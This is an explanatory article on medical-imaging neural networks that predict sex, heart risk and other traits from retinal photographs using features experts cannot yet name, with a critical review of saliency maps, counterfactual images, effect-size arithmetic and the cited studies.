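# Scientific Predictors That Rely on Features Scientists Cannot Name

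## What it means for a predictor to use a feature nobody can name

A neural network can tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but eye doctors cannot. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, cite a 2018 model that, given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, would correctly tell which was which about 97% of the time. The eye doctors they tested picked the man's eye 51.6% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

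A predictor is a model trained to predict an outcome, such as sex or survival, from data, such as an image. A feature is a property of the input that carries information about the outcome and affects the model's prediction. A feature is unnamed if no expert can yet describe it in words or measure it by a stated rule. Machine learning has produced a number of predictors that use unnamed features, both in medicine and in the sciences.

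### How a network comes to have its own features

The network learns these features from examples; nobody programs them in. An image enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a cut-off. The weights start out random or come from a network trained on everyday photographs. Engineers then supply thousands of images with known outcomes. After each batch, an algorithm works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. Early layers usually end up responding to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these. Training keeps combinations that lower the error, whether or not anyone has a word for them, and the result is tens of millions of unlabelled numbers.

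A network of that size can also memorise its training images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled at random, and the networks still got more than 95% of the training images right. On images outside the training set they did no better than guessing. Delavari and colleagues ran the same control with shuffled sexes, and their network stayed at chance too. Researchers therefore judge a predictor on data it did not train on. Memorising cannot help there, so a predictor that keeps beating chance must be responding to something in the images that carries information about the outcome. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, base their method on this inference. They first train a classifier, and if it does well, they assume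 that the images contain information about the outcome.

The inference establishes only that there is a signal in the images as collected, which may or may not be a signal in the patient. Test images often come from the same clinics and cameras as the training images and share their quirks. Testing at another hospital removes some of these shared quirks, but not the ones both hospitals have in common. The accuracy figure also doesn't show what the signal is.

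### Four things the signal might be

The least surprising possibility is that experts already know the sign but overlooked it or never used it for this purpose. Lang and colleagues examined eight predictors that used retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. Their classifier for smoking responded to widened retinal veins. Researchers had already linked wide veins to smoking, but doctors have easier ways to find out whether a patient smokes.

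In other cases the sign is new, but people can describe it once someone has found it. The sex classifier in the same study gave a more "male" prediction the more clearly the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, showed through. This sign is still only a candidate, because earlier research suggested the opposite, and the study's expert panel suspected that short-sightedness or eye pigmentation might have differed between the men and women in that dataset.

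The signal may also be spread over many weak signs that predict the outcome only when combined. In that case there is no single thing to name, and a correct description might be a list of fifty measurements and their weights.

Finally, the feature may be a shortcut, such as a confounder or an acquisition artefact. A confounder is linked to both the input and the outcome, so a model can use it to predict the outcome without detecting the supposed cause. Lang and colleagues' classifier for low blood haemoglobin responded to eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same eyeliner attribute also pushed up the prediction that the patient was female. An acquisition artefact is a trace of how people collected the data, such as exposure, scanner or staining. The classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to exposure, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction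 of the effect. This may be because staff often X-ray sicker patients in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more.

One predictor can use all of these at once. Eyeliner is easy to describe, so describing a feature doesn't show that anyone has learned something about the body.

### AUC, effect size and choosing between a pair

The usual measure of a predictor is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, and a model can rank cases well but still make useless decisions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays on X-rays from Stanford. Its AUC for fluid in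 the lungs was still above 0.82, but at the original cut-off, the share of true cases it caught fell from 42% to under 1%.

For a single measurement, such as the width of a blood vessel, researchers more often report the effect size d, the gap between two group means in standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same variance, one formula links the two measures:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

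Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If we draw one person from each group and subtract one measurement from the other, the average difference is the gap between the means. The difference has twice the variance of a single measurement because the two draws are independent, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. The chance that the difference is positive is then Φ of the gap divided by that standard deviation, which is Φ(d/√2).

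In a made-up example, some vessel averages 102 micrometres wide in men and 100 in women, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. The effect size d is then 2/4 = 0.5, and the AUC is Φ(0.354), or about 0.64, which makes vessel width a poor test of sex. Now suppose there are sixteen such signs, all equally strong and statistically independent of one another within each sex. The combined effect size of independent signs is the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes, so together they give d = 0.5 × √16 = 2 and an AUC of about 0.92. A network that adds up all sixteen could therefore predict sex well, even though a person examining any one of them would see little difference between men and women.

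The AUC also lets us compare people with models on the same scale. When people see two images, one from each class, and choose which is positive, their percentage of correct choices estimates the AUC. The ophthalmologists' 51.6% therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.516. Ordinary accuracy, measured by classifying one image at a time, is usually lower. In the sixteen-sign example, with equal numbers of men and women and the best possible cut-off, it would be 84%, compared with 92% for choosing within pairs.

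### Grades of naming

Researchers can partly succeed in naming a feature, and their progress can be divided into four grades. A feature is located when they know where in the input the signal lies, for instance at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. It is described when they can say which property of that place matters, such as a darker rim. It is verified when somebody has confirmed that property by measuring it on new data. The named features are sufficient when they recover most of the model's performance.

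A feature can be verified and still be far from sufficient to explain a predictor's performance. Delavari and colleagues confirmed five differences between male and female retinas. Their effect sizes were 0.35 to 1.07 in a first sample of 100 images, but only 0.19 to 0.30 in 400 new images. Some shrinkage is expected when the differences that stand out are selected from a small sample. By the formula above, someone using the strongest of the five could tell which of two retinas was male and which was female about 58% of the time. The differences look real, but individually they explain very little of what the best networks do.

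The share recovered is how much of a model's performance, or of the variation in its outputs, the named features reproduce. It depends a good deal on how it is calculated. In the made-up example, one sign out of sixteen lifts the AUC from 0.50 to 0.64, while the full predictor reaches 0.92. That sign recovers a third of the performance above chance on the AUC scale but a quarter on the d scale. Shares computed from AUC therefore make the first named feature look more important than it is.

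Named measurements can also match a model's accuracy without being what the model uses, since two different methods may reach the same answer. Delavari and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study that tested some forty retinal measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. Reproducing the model's outputs case by case, including its mistakes, is better evidence of what it uses than matching its overall score.

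People may not be able to learn the feature, because even a verified difference can be too small to see. But they sometimes learn from examples what no one has put into words. In the most encouraging precedent, which predates deep learning, the feature was hard to find but easy to teach. Sorting day-old chicks by sex reputedly took years to learn, until two psychologists, Biederman and Shiffrar, explained one simple distinguishing feature to beginners. According to Delavari and colleagues, the beginners quickly performed on a par with professionals.

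### What each tool can answer

A saliency map is a heat map of the input regions that most affected a prediction. At best, it shows where a feature is, but not whether the colour, width, texture or shape of the highlighted object made the difference. When a signal is spread over the whole image, as exposure is, even the location is of little help.

To try to identify the feature a model uses, researchers can generate counterfactual images, which are copies of an input altered so that the model's prediction changes. Lang and colleagues' tool, StylEx, trains an image generator guided by the classifier, so that the copies keep the properties the classifier responds to. The generator has internal settings that each control some aspect of the picture. StylEx raises and lowers these one at a time, records how much the classifier's output changes, and keeps the settings that change it most. A panel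 of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then compares the altered pictures and tries to say what changed and why it might matter.

This can yield a description, as it did with the eyeliner. But a generator can only vary features it has learned to generate, and the panel has to recognise the change. A change that moves the prediction also shows only what the classifier responds to, which may be unrelated to the disease. Lang and colleagues state that their images suggest hypotheses and don't establish causes.

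Another approach starts with measurements that researchers can already define. They fit a regression or an equally transparent model to these measurements and compare its performance with the network's. This is the most direct way to estimate how much of the network's performance the named measurements can recover, and so to argue that they are sufficient, but it cannot find a feature that nobody thought to measure.

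A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a predictor's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each part corresponds to something a person could recognise. They can see which inputs activate a part most strongly, and can switch it off to test whether the prediction depends on it. They still have to name what those inputs share, and there may be no word for it.

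Formula search, or symbolic regression, produces an equation. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe two main approaches. One, used by the popular program PySR, builds expressions from elementary operations and keeps those that best balance accuracy and simplicity. The other, which includes an algorithm called SINDy, starts from a library of candidate terms and keeps as few as the data require. An equation is about as explicit as a description can get, but the method needs suitable variables. It therefore works far better for planets, whose positions and speeds astronomers already measure, than for the raw pixels of a tissue slide. Noise also causes problems, particularly when the equation involves rates of change, although newer variants handle it better. Vinuesa and colleagues are willing to give up some accuracy for a simpler law, which is often good science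 but can make sufficiency harder to achieve.

### How far to trust a saliency map

Saliency maps are among the most common of these tools in medical imaging, and there is fairly strong evidence against taking them at face value. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they compared maps from a trained network before and after replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains the prediction should change a great deal in both tests.

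Randomising the network's weights changed the maps made from plain gradients (how much the output would move if each pixel changed slightly) and those from Grad-CAM, a popular method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. It hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An intermediate group was perhaps more worrying, since the picture itself can show through a map and make it look sensible. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of the network had been randomised, even though the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down.

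This result applies to particular methods. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified does respond to randomised weights. But in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for moderately rich classes of model, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the model's output relative to a baseline, and linear if the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. Integrated Gradients and another popular method, SHAP, are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then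 running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it.

Comparisons with radiologists give similar results. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than that of human radiologists. For tubes and other support devices, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.969, while the map's peak landed on the device only 36% of the time. As the paper notes, the fault may lie with the model instead of the map, since a classifier that gets the right answer from the wrong place would produce the same mismatch. An unnamed feature is even harder to check, because no expert can draw the reference outline.

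In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warned that the failures of current explanation methods can lead to bad decisions about individual patients. They urged rigorous testing of medical models, inside and outside the hospital that built them, instead of requiring explanations.

Chapagai and colleagues have since tested whether maps can warn of a model's errors. Their Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weights test, but that test is easy to pass. On the Stanford images, the peak of the map from their better-localising network fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They then measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. With the detector calibrated at the training hospital,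 the addition never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, it made the detector worse for one of the two networks, because concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital but went with fewer in Hanoi.

Researchers have also tried to test faithfulness directly, by checking whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, replaces the most highlighted pixels with values from their neighbours and checks that the score drops more than it does when the least highlighted ones are replaced. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, two methods consistently outperformed class-specific alternatives, but which of the two was better depended on how the test was set up.

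Someone looking for a new sign can work from weaker evidence than a doctor deciding about one patient, because a hint is enough if a proper measurement follows. Delavari and colleagues used maps from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed Adebayo's checks, along with other visualisations, only as a "source of inspiration" for hypotheses to test on separate images. The five differences they confirmed rest on those tests, so a bad map would not invalidate them, but it would weaken any claim that these are the differences the network was using.

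## Telling sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a model on about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 people. They were mainly interested in heart disease, and sex was one of several risk factors they predicted. About 48,000 of the people were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The rest were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The volunteers were about 90% white and mostly free of diabetes, while the patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic, and their clinics used several makes of camera. The team tested the model on 12,026 other volunteers and 999 other patients. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups, which means that the model can pick the man's eye out of a pair,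 one from a man and one from a woman, 97% of the time.

Because the score was the same in two such different groups, the signal is unlikely to be specific to one population. The matching scores are weaker evidence against an artefact of how the images were taken, because both test groups came from the same sources as the training images.

Other teams have since reported similar results. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* gives an AUC of 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person. Its model did better on people aged 40 to 65 (0.96) than on older people (0.90).

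Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested their model on photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training images. They are clinicians and built it with a Google service that designs and trains a network without the user writing code. After training on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, the model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on later photographs from the same study. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera, accuracy fell to 78.6%, compared with 54% for always answering "female".

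Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. The model correctly classified 85.4% of the 144 photographs without disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest sight, but only 69.4% of the 108 with such disease. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters to the prediction. That is plausible, but an eye with a damaged fovea often has damage elsewhere too. The model trained on photographs of UK Biobank volunteers, who are generally healthy, so it may simply do badly on images unlike those.

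Korot and colleagues also ran the model on 714 UK Biobank photographs that they had excluded as too poor to grade, and it still got 77.0% right. So a good part of the signal survives blur and bad lighting. They suggest that the model picks up slight differences in brightness that people can't distinguish. Overall colour or an artefact would also survive in a poor photograph.

### Where the signal lies

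Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to find out which regions mattered. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for the sex predictions without knowing what each map was supposed to explain. They agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%, but they also ticked "nonspecific features" in half of them. The maps are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97, because they came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate.

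Another group used BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores, so it is easy to see which patches count towards which answer. Delavari and colleagues recount that most of the evidence for "male" came from patches at the optic disc, and most of the evidence for "female" from patches at the macula, the central area around the fovea. The group said that the specific differences within those areas were still unknown. BagNet did about as well as a standard network, so large-scale geometry, such as the angle between two distant vessels, can't be essential for predicting sex this accurately.

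Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, moved from locating the features towards describing them. They trained a network that reached 82.9% accuracy on UK Biobank photographs, then moved a grey square across each image and recorded how much the output changed. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the disc had a strong effect about 80% of the time, and covering the centre of the macula did so about half the time. Their colleagues had already proposed explanations ranging from the thickness of the choroid to traces of mascara.

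Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation, among others. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina's light-sensing cells. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified their photographs as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female. The researchers also marked the optic disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, and found that their sizes and positions overlapped too much between the sexes to tell them apart. The angle between certain vessels leaving the disc did differ. They noticed this by looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores.

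### Measurements chosen by people

A Japanese group had reached the vessel angles from the other direction, starting with known anatomy. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, photographed 112 healthy eyes and measured the colour around the disc, how oval the disc was and the course of the main vessels. They combined about forty such measurements in a ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that maximise

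Σᵢ [yᵢxᵢβ − log(1 + exp(xᵢβ))] − λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

xᵢ holds the measurements of person i, and yᵢ is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other. The first sum is larger when the weights make the observed sexes more probable. The second sum penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with forty measurements and 112 eyes would mostly fit noise. To test the regression, the group left out one eye at a time, fitted the weights to the others and predicted the sex for that eye.

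The result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 77.9%, according to the same group's later paper on schoolchildren, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023). Korot and colleagues and Dieck and colleagues also call it an AUC, but Delavari and colleagues call it classification accuracy.

The same confusion affects a larger study by the group, *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023), which covered people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The group's later papers give its "accuracy" as 80.4%. One of these, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024), includes enough data to check that figure. The regression gives each eye a score, called the fundus sex index, from 0 (masculine)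 to 1 (feminine). The score averaged 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each. That makes d about 1.26, which implies an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74% with the best cut-off. So the 80.4% is almost certainly an AUC too.

The AUC of 0.80 from named measurements is 65% of the way from chance to 0.97 on the AUC scale and 46% on the d scale, although the two AUCs come from very different populations. According to the group, women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. In men, more of the choroid's vessels tend to show through, as the StylEx images also suggested.

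The study of schoolchildren gives some reason to think that these differences are biological. The group photographed the same 109 children every year from the age of about eight and a half. The AUC was 0.56 in the first year and 0.46 in the second, then rose to 0.66 and 0.73 as the children approached puberty. Each figure is rough because there were so few children, but there is no obvious reason for a camera artefact to grow at that age. Even in the last year, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls. Including the others still improved the prediction, and Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the networks probably work the same way, by adding up many small differences.

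### From fourteen hypotheses to five

Delavari and colleagues took their hypotheses from a network instead of from known anatomy. They trained it on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, excluding diseased ones so that it couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. They mirrored the photographs of right eyes so that the optic disc was always on the same side. The AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from Vancouver and 0.66 on a public collection from many hospitals and cameras.

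Next the team looked at saliency maps and at photographs that an algorithm had altered to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels. The optic disc became sharper in the "male" versions and faded in the "female" ones. The team hypothesized from these images that the vessels and disc are both more prominent in men, and turned this into 14 measurable predictions. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs the network had never used, then retested the ones that held up on 400 more.

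These are the ten measurements with a p-value below 0.05 in the first test:

| Measurement | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 new photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches in the vessel network | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
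| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | no |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | no |
| Vessel coverage, macula | 0.39 | not retested | – |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |

The paper's text gives the number as nine. It includes the macula and omits vessel coverage of the whole photograph, while the retest included that coverage and omitted the macula. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the five verified differences. The retest was clearly necessary, because disc area and overall vessel coverage seemed to be strong signs in the first sample but almost disappeared in the second. The darker ring was the weakest of the ten signs in the first sample but weakened the least in the second. It also has independent support from Yamashita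 and colleagues, who used a different method in another country and found more green and blue light around the disc in women.

The paper states only that it used two-sample t-tests, but its p-values fit one-sided tests. For disc brightness, d is 0.072 with two groups of 50, so t = d × √(50/2) = 0.36. The two-sided p-value would be 0.72 and the one-sided value 0.36; the paper reports 0.361. One-sided tests are defensible here because the directions were fixed in advance. But men's discs were predicted to be brighter and turned out slightly darker, so a one-sided test in the predicted direction would have given 0.64.

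Two-sided tests would double the p-values. Only three of the five differences (nodes, branches and the darker ring) would then stay below 0.05 in the retest, and the ring would not have qualified for the retest because its p-value in the first sample would have been 0.087. The tests also treat every photograph as independent. By the paper's counts, the 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients must have contributed both eyes, which makes the p-values somewhat too small.

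Four of the five differences concern vessels, and three of those (nodes, branches and total length) are nearly the same measurement. A separate program traced the vessels, and it would presumably trace more of them in a sharper or better-lit photograph. The study therefore seems to have verified two differences, a darker ring and a richer visible vessel network, with stronger support for the darker ring.

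### Teaching the difference to people

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person first judged 100 pairs, choosing which eye was the man's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short illustrated presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave no advantage before or after training.

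An earlier attempt was much less successful. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on features such as the vessel angles, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, and the best reached around 70%. Judging one image at a time is harder than judging pairs, but 54% on single images corresponds to only about 56% on pairs. So practice with feedback doesn't help much by itself, at least among casual visitors to a website, and the features that Delavari and colleagues taught seem more useful.

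Delavari and colleagues point out that their trained observers did about as well as their network, which they say is consistent with people having learned everything the network uses to tell sex. But they don't report whether the observers and the network made the same mistakes.

People judging by eye were correct on 66% of pairs, slightly more than the five verified differences seem to explain. If those differences were independent and people combined them perfectly, the formula from the first section gives a combined d of 0.55, or 65% correct on pairs. Counting the three overlapping vessel measurements as one lowers this to 62%. The pairs may have come from photographs with larger differences than the 400 used for the retest, or people may have learned something during the 50 practice pairs that nobody had described to them. A group that practised with feedback but saw no presentation would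 have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### How many weak signs would it take?

The strongest verified difference, the number of nodes, gives an AUC of only about 0.58 on its own. An AUC of 0.97 requires a standardized difference between the sexes of d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.97), which is about 2.66.

The five verified differences have an average d of about 0.25. Combining n independent signs of that strength gives a d of 0.25 × √n, so the number of signs required for a d of 2.66 is (2.66/0.25)², or about 113. By the same calculation, the AUC of 0.73 that Delavari and colleagues' network reached requires only about 12 signs, and Korot and colleagues' 0.93 requires about 70.

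These numbers assume that every sign follows a normal distribution with equal variance in both sexes, that all are equally strong, that the model weighs them in the best possible way and that they are independent within each sex. The last assumption matters most. If every pair of signs has a correlation of ρ, and all of them are scored so that higher means more male, n signs combine to

d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

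As n grows, this approaches d/√ρ. With d = 0.25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the limit is 0.79, so adding more signs could never raise the AUC above about 0.71. Many retinal measurements surely correlate more strongly than that, so a hundred more signs like the five verified ones would probably fall well short.

Correlation between measurements can also improve prediction. Suppose one measurement is slightly larger in men and another slightly larger in women, each with a d of 0.25, and the two have a correlation of 0.98 within each sex. Neither predicts sex well alone. But subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all the variation they share and leaves a d of 2.5, which gives an AUC of 0.96. Two measurements could therefore predict sex as well as a hundred, if somebody thought of comparing them. There could also be a single strong feature that no one has measured.

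The arithmetic doesn't prove that the signal is spread out, but other evidence suggests it is. A d of 2.66 is larger than the difference in height between men and women on Kumejima, which is about 2.1, calculated from the heights that Yamashita and colleagues reported in 2024. If a single visible feature separated the sexes better than height does, ophthalmologists would probably have noticed it in the past century and a half. The amount of data the networks need also fits a spread-out signal. A network could probably learn one simple, strong sign from a few thousand images, but the AUC was only 0.73 with about 3,300 training images, rising to 0.93 with 174,000 and 0.97 with 1.78 million. This comparison is loose because the studies also differed in their networks, cameras and patients.

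The missing part may also be hard to see in photographs. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, describes a classifier that scored 0.80 on photographs and 0.90 on three-dimensional scans of the retina. Some of the difference between the sexes may therefore lie in tissue thickness, which a flat photograph records only indirectly.

### Recent work

Research since 2023 has mostly used the known differences and has added few new ones. In its 2024 paper, the Kumejima group examined what its fundus sex index reflects. It found no link with body height among men or among women, but a faint one with eye length. Within each sex, people with longer eyes had slightly more masculine scores, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.13. Eye length can't explain everything in the index. The group reports that the main vessels run closer to the fovea in longer eyes,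 but they run closer in women than in men, even though women have shorter eyes.

In March 2026 the group published *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026). Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine scores than other women, but men showed no such pattern. This evidence is weak because only 27 women had diabetes, and when the group put all the factors into one regression, only sex was significantly related to the index. The paper still calls the features behind the networks' predictions "elusive" and says its own 42 measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes.

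Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) extended the group's work to diseased eyes in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, using 2,967 photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar, but imperfectly, since 16% of the men's photographs came from white patients and 9% of the women's. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men's. The team suggests that the disease may progress differently in each sex, with women more prone to swelling at the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels.

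This is still a hypothesis, like the one the team had in its earlier study before measuring anything, and the team writes that the specific features "remain unclear". The maps come from Guided Grad-CAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks. The team thinks the difference between the sexes in these maps is a sign of the disease, because its maps of healthy eyes highlighted the same structures in both sexes. But in a study that was not about diabetes, BagNet had already drawn its evidence for men from the disc and for women from the macula. The pattern may therefore be part of how networks tell the sexes apart in any eye.

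## Heart risk, smoking and blood values from photographs of the eye

Poplin and colleagues predicted more than sex from retinal photographs. For numerical outcomes, they compared the model's average error with the error from guessing the average for everyone. In the UK Biobank volunteers, the model's estimates of age were off by 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 for guessing the average. For systolic blood pressure, the pressure when the heart contracts, the error was 11.35 mmHg (11.23 in the abstract), compared with 14.57. The model explained 74% of the variation in age but only 36% of the variation in blood pressure. Its blood pressure predictions levelled off above about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the highest pressures.

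Other results were weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the model explained just 9% of the variation in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Some of the apparent errors on smoking may be due to patients misreporting whether they smoked, since the labels came from questionnaires.

These models predict less well on data unlike their training data. Betzler, Rim and colleagues reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging* (2022) and found that the models explained 74% to 92% of the variation in age on data similar to their training data. One team's model explained 36% to 63% on outside datasets. The same team's models for height and weight, trained on South Koreans, explained at most 8% of the variation in UK Biobank.

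### How much of the heart risk is age and blood pressure

Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict who would have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Only 105 people in the test group had one. These are the AUCs:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure alone | 0.66 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
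| The same five factors and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a standard European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph predicts heart risk nearly as well as the usual factors, but adding it to them improves the prediction very little. We would expect this if the network estimates heart risk mainly by estimating age, blood pressure and the other known factors. A gain of 0.01 in AUC isn't necessarily trivial. By the formulas in the first section, an independent sign would need an effect size d of about 0.27 to raise the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73. But with so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the combined model's AUC ran from 0.69 to 0.77, so the photograph could easily add no information.

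Recent studies have included more cardiovascular events. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (Syed, Trucco and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on 1,241 Scots with type 2 diabetes, of whom 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The network had an AUC of 0.697, the same as the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American risk calculator based on factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Combining the two with a genetic risk score raised the AUC to 0.728.

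The photograph seems to contribute about 0.02 of that gain in AUC over the calculator alone. The network's score and the calculator's had a correlation of 0.66. The formula for correlated signs in the last section gives a combined AUC of about 0.715 for two equally strong signs with that correlation. The genetic score was almost unrelated to either, and adding it should raise the AUC to about 0.725, close to the reported figure.

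That doesn't necessarily mean it reveals anything new. The calculator fitted these patients poorly. It predicted events in 35% of them on average, but about 23% had one during follow-up. If the calculator gives age the wrong weight in people with diabetes, a network that estimates age from the retina could improve the prediction by correcting that weight.

*Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification* (Zhao, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict a health score that averages eight measures, including diet, sleep, blood pressure and blood sugar. In a test on 25,750 UK Biobank volunteers, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real score. People in the second-highest quarter of predicted scores died at half the rate of those in the lowest quarter. Adjusting for age, sex and social background shrank the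 difference to 14%, so those known factors accounted for most of it.

After further adjustment for the real health score, each standard deviation increase in the predicted score was still associated with a 10% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. This corresponds to a d of about 0.1, or an AUC of 0.53, so the predicted score adds real but very little information. Zhao and colleagues report that their score predicts outcomes about as well as the Pooled Cohort Equations, but this is less impressive because every model in the comparison also included age and sex.

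Predictions of age have improved. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026) reports an average error of 2.85 years in UK Biobank. People whose retinas looked older than their true age were more likely to develop cardiovascular disease later. One plausible explanation is that retinal blood vessels show the effects of years of high blood pressure, which a clinic measures only a few times. In that case the photograph would provide a better measurement of a known cause, not evidence of a new one.

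### Turning vessels into numbers

In the heat maps from Poplin and colleagues, ophthalmologists saw vessels highlighted in 98% of those for systolic pressure, 95% of those for age and 91% of those for smoking. For diastolic pressure, the pressure between beats, they saw vessels highlighted in only 29% and "nonspecific features" in 97%. Yet the model predicted diastolic pressure almost as well as systolic, and the two pressures tend to rise and fall together. It would be odd if the two predictions depended on such different parts of the retina, so these maps are weak evidence even of which parts the model uses.

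Researchers can measure vessels, and have done so for decades. Wide veins and narrow arterioles (the smallest arteries) were known signs of cardiovascular disease before deep learning. Measuring them by hand was laborious and hard to reproduce, according to *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, a 2026 review, but software now does much of the measuring.

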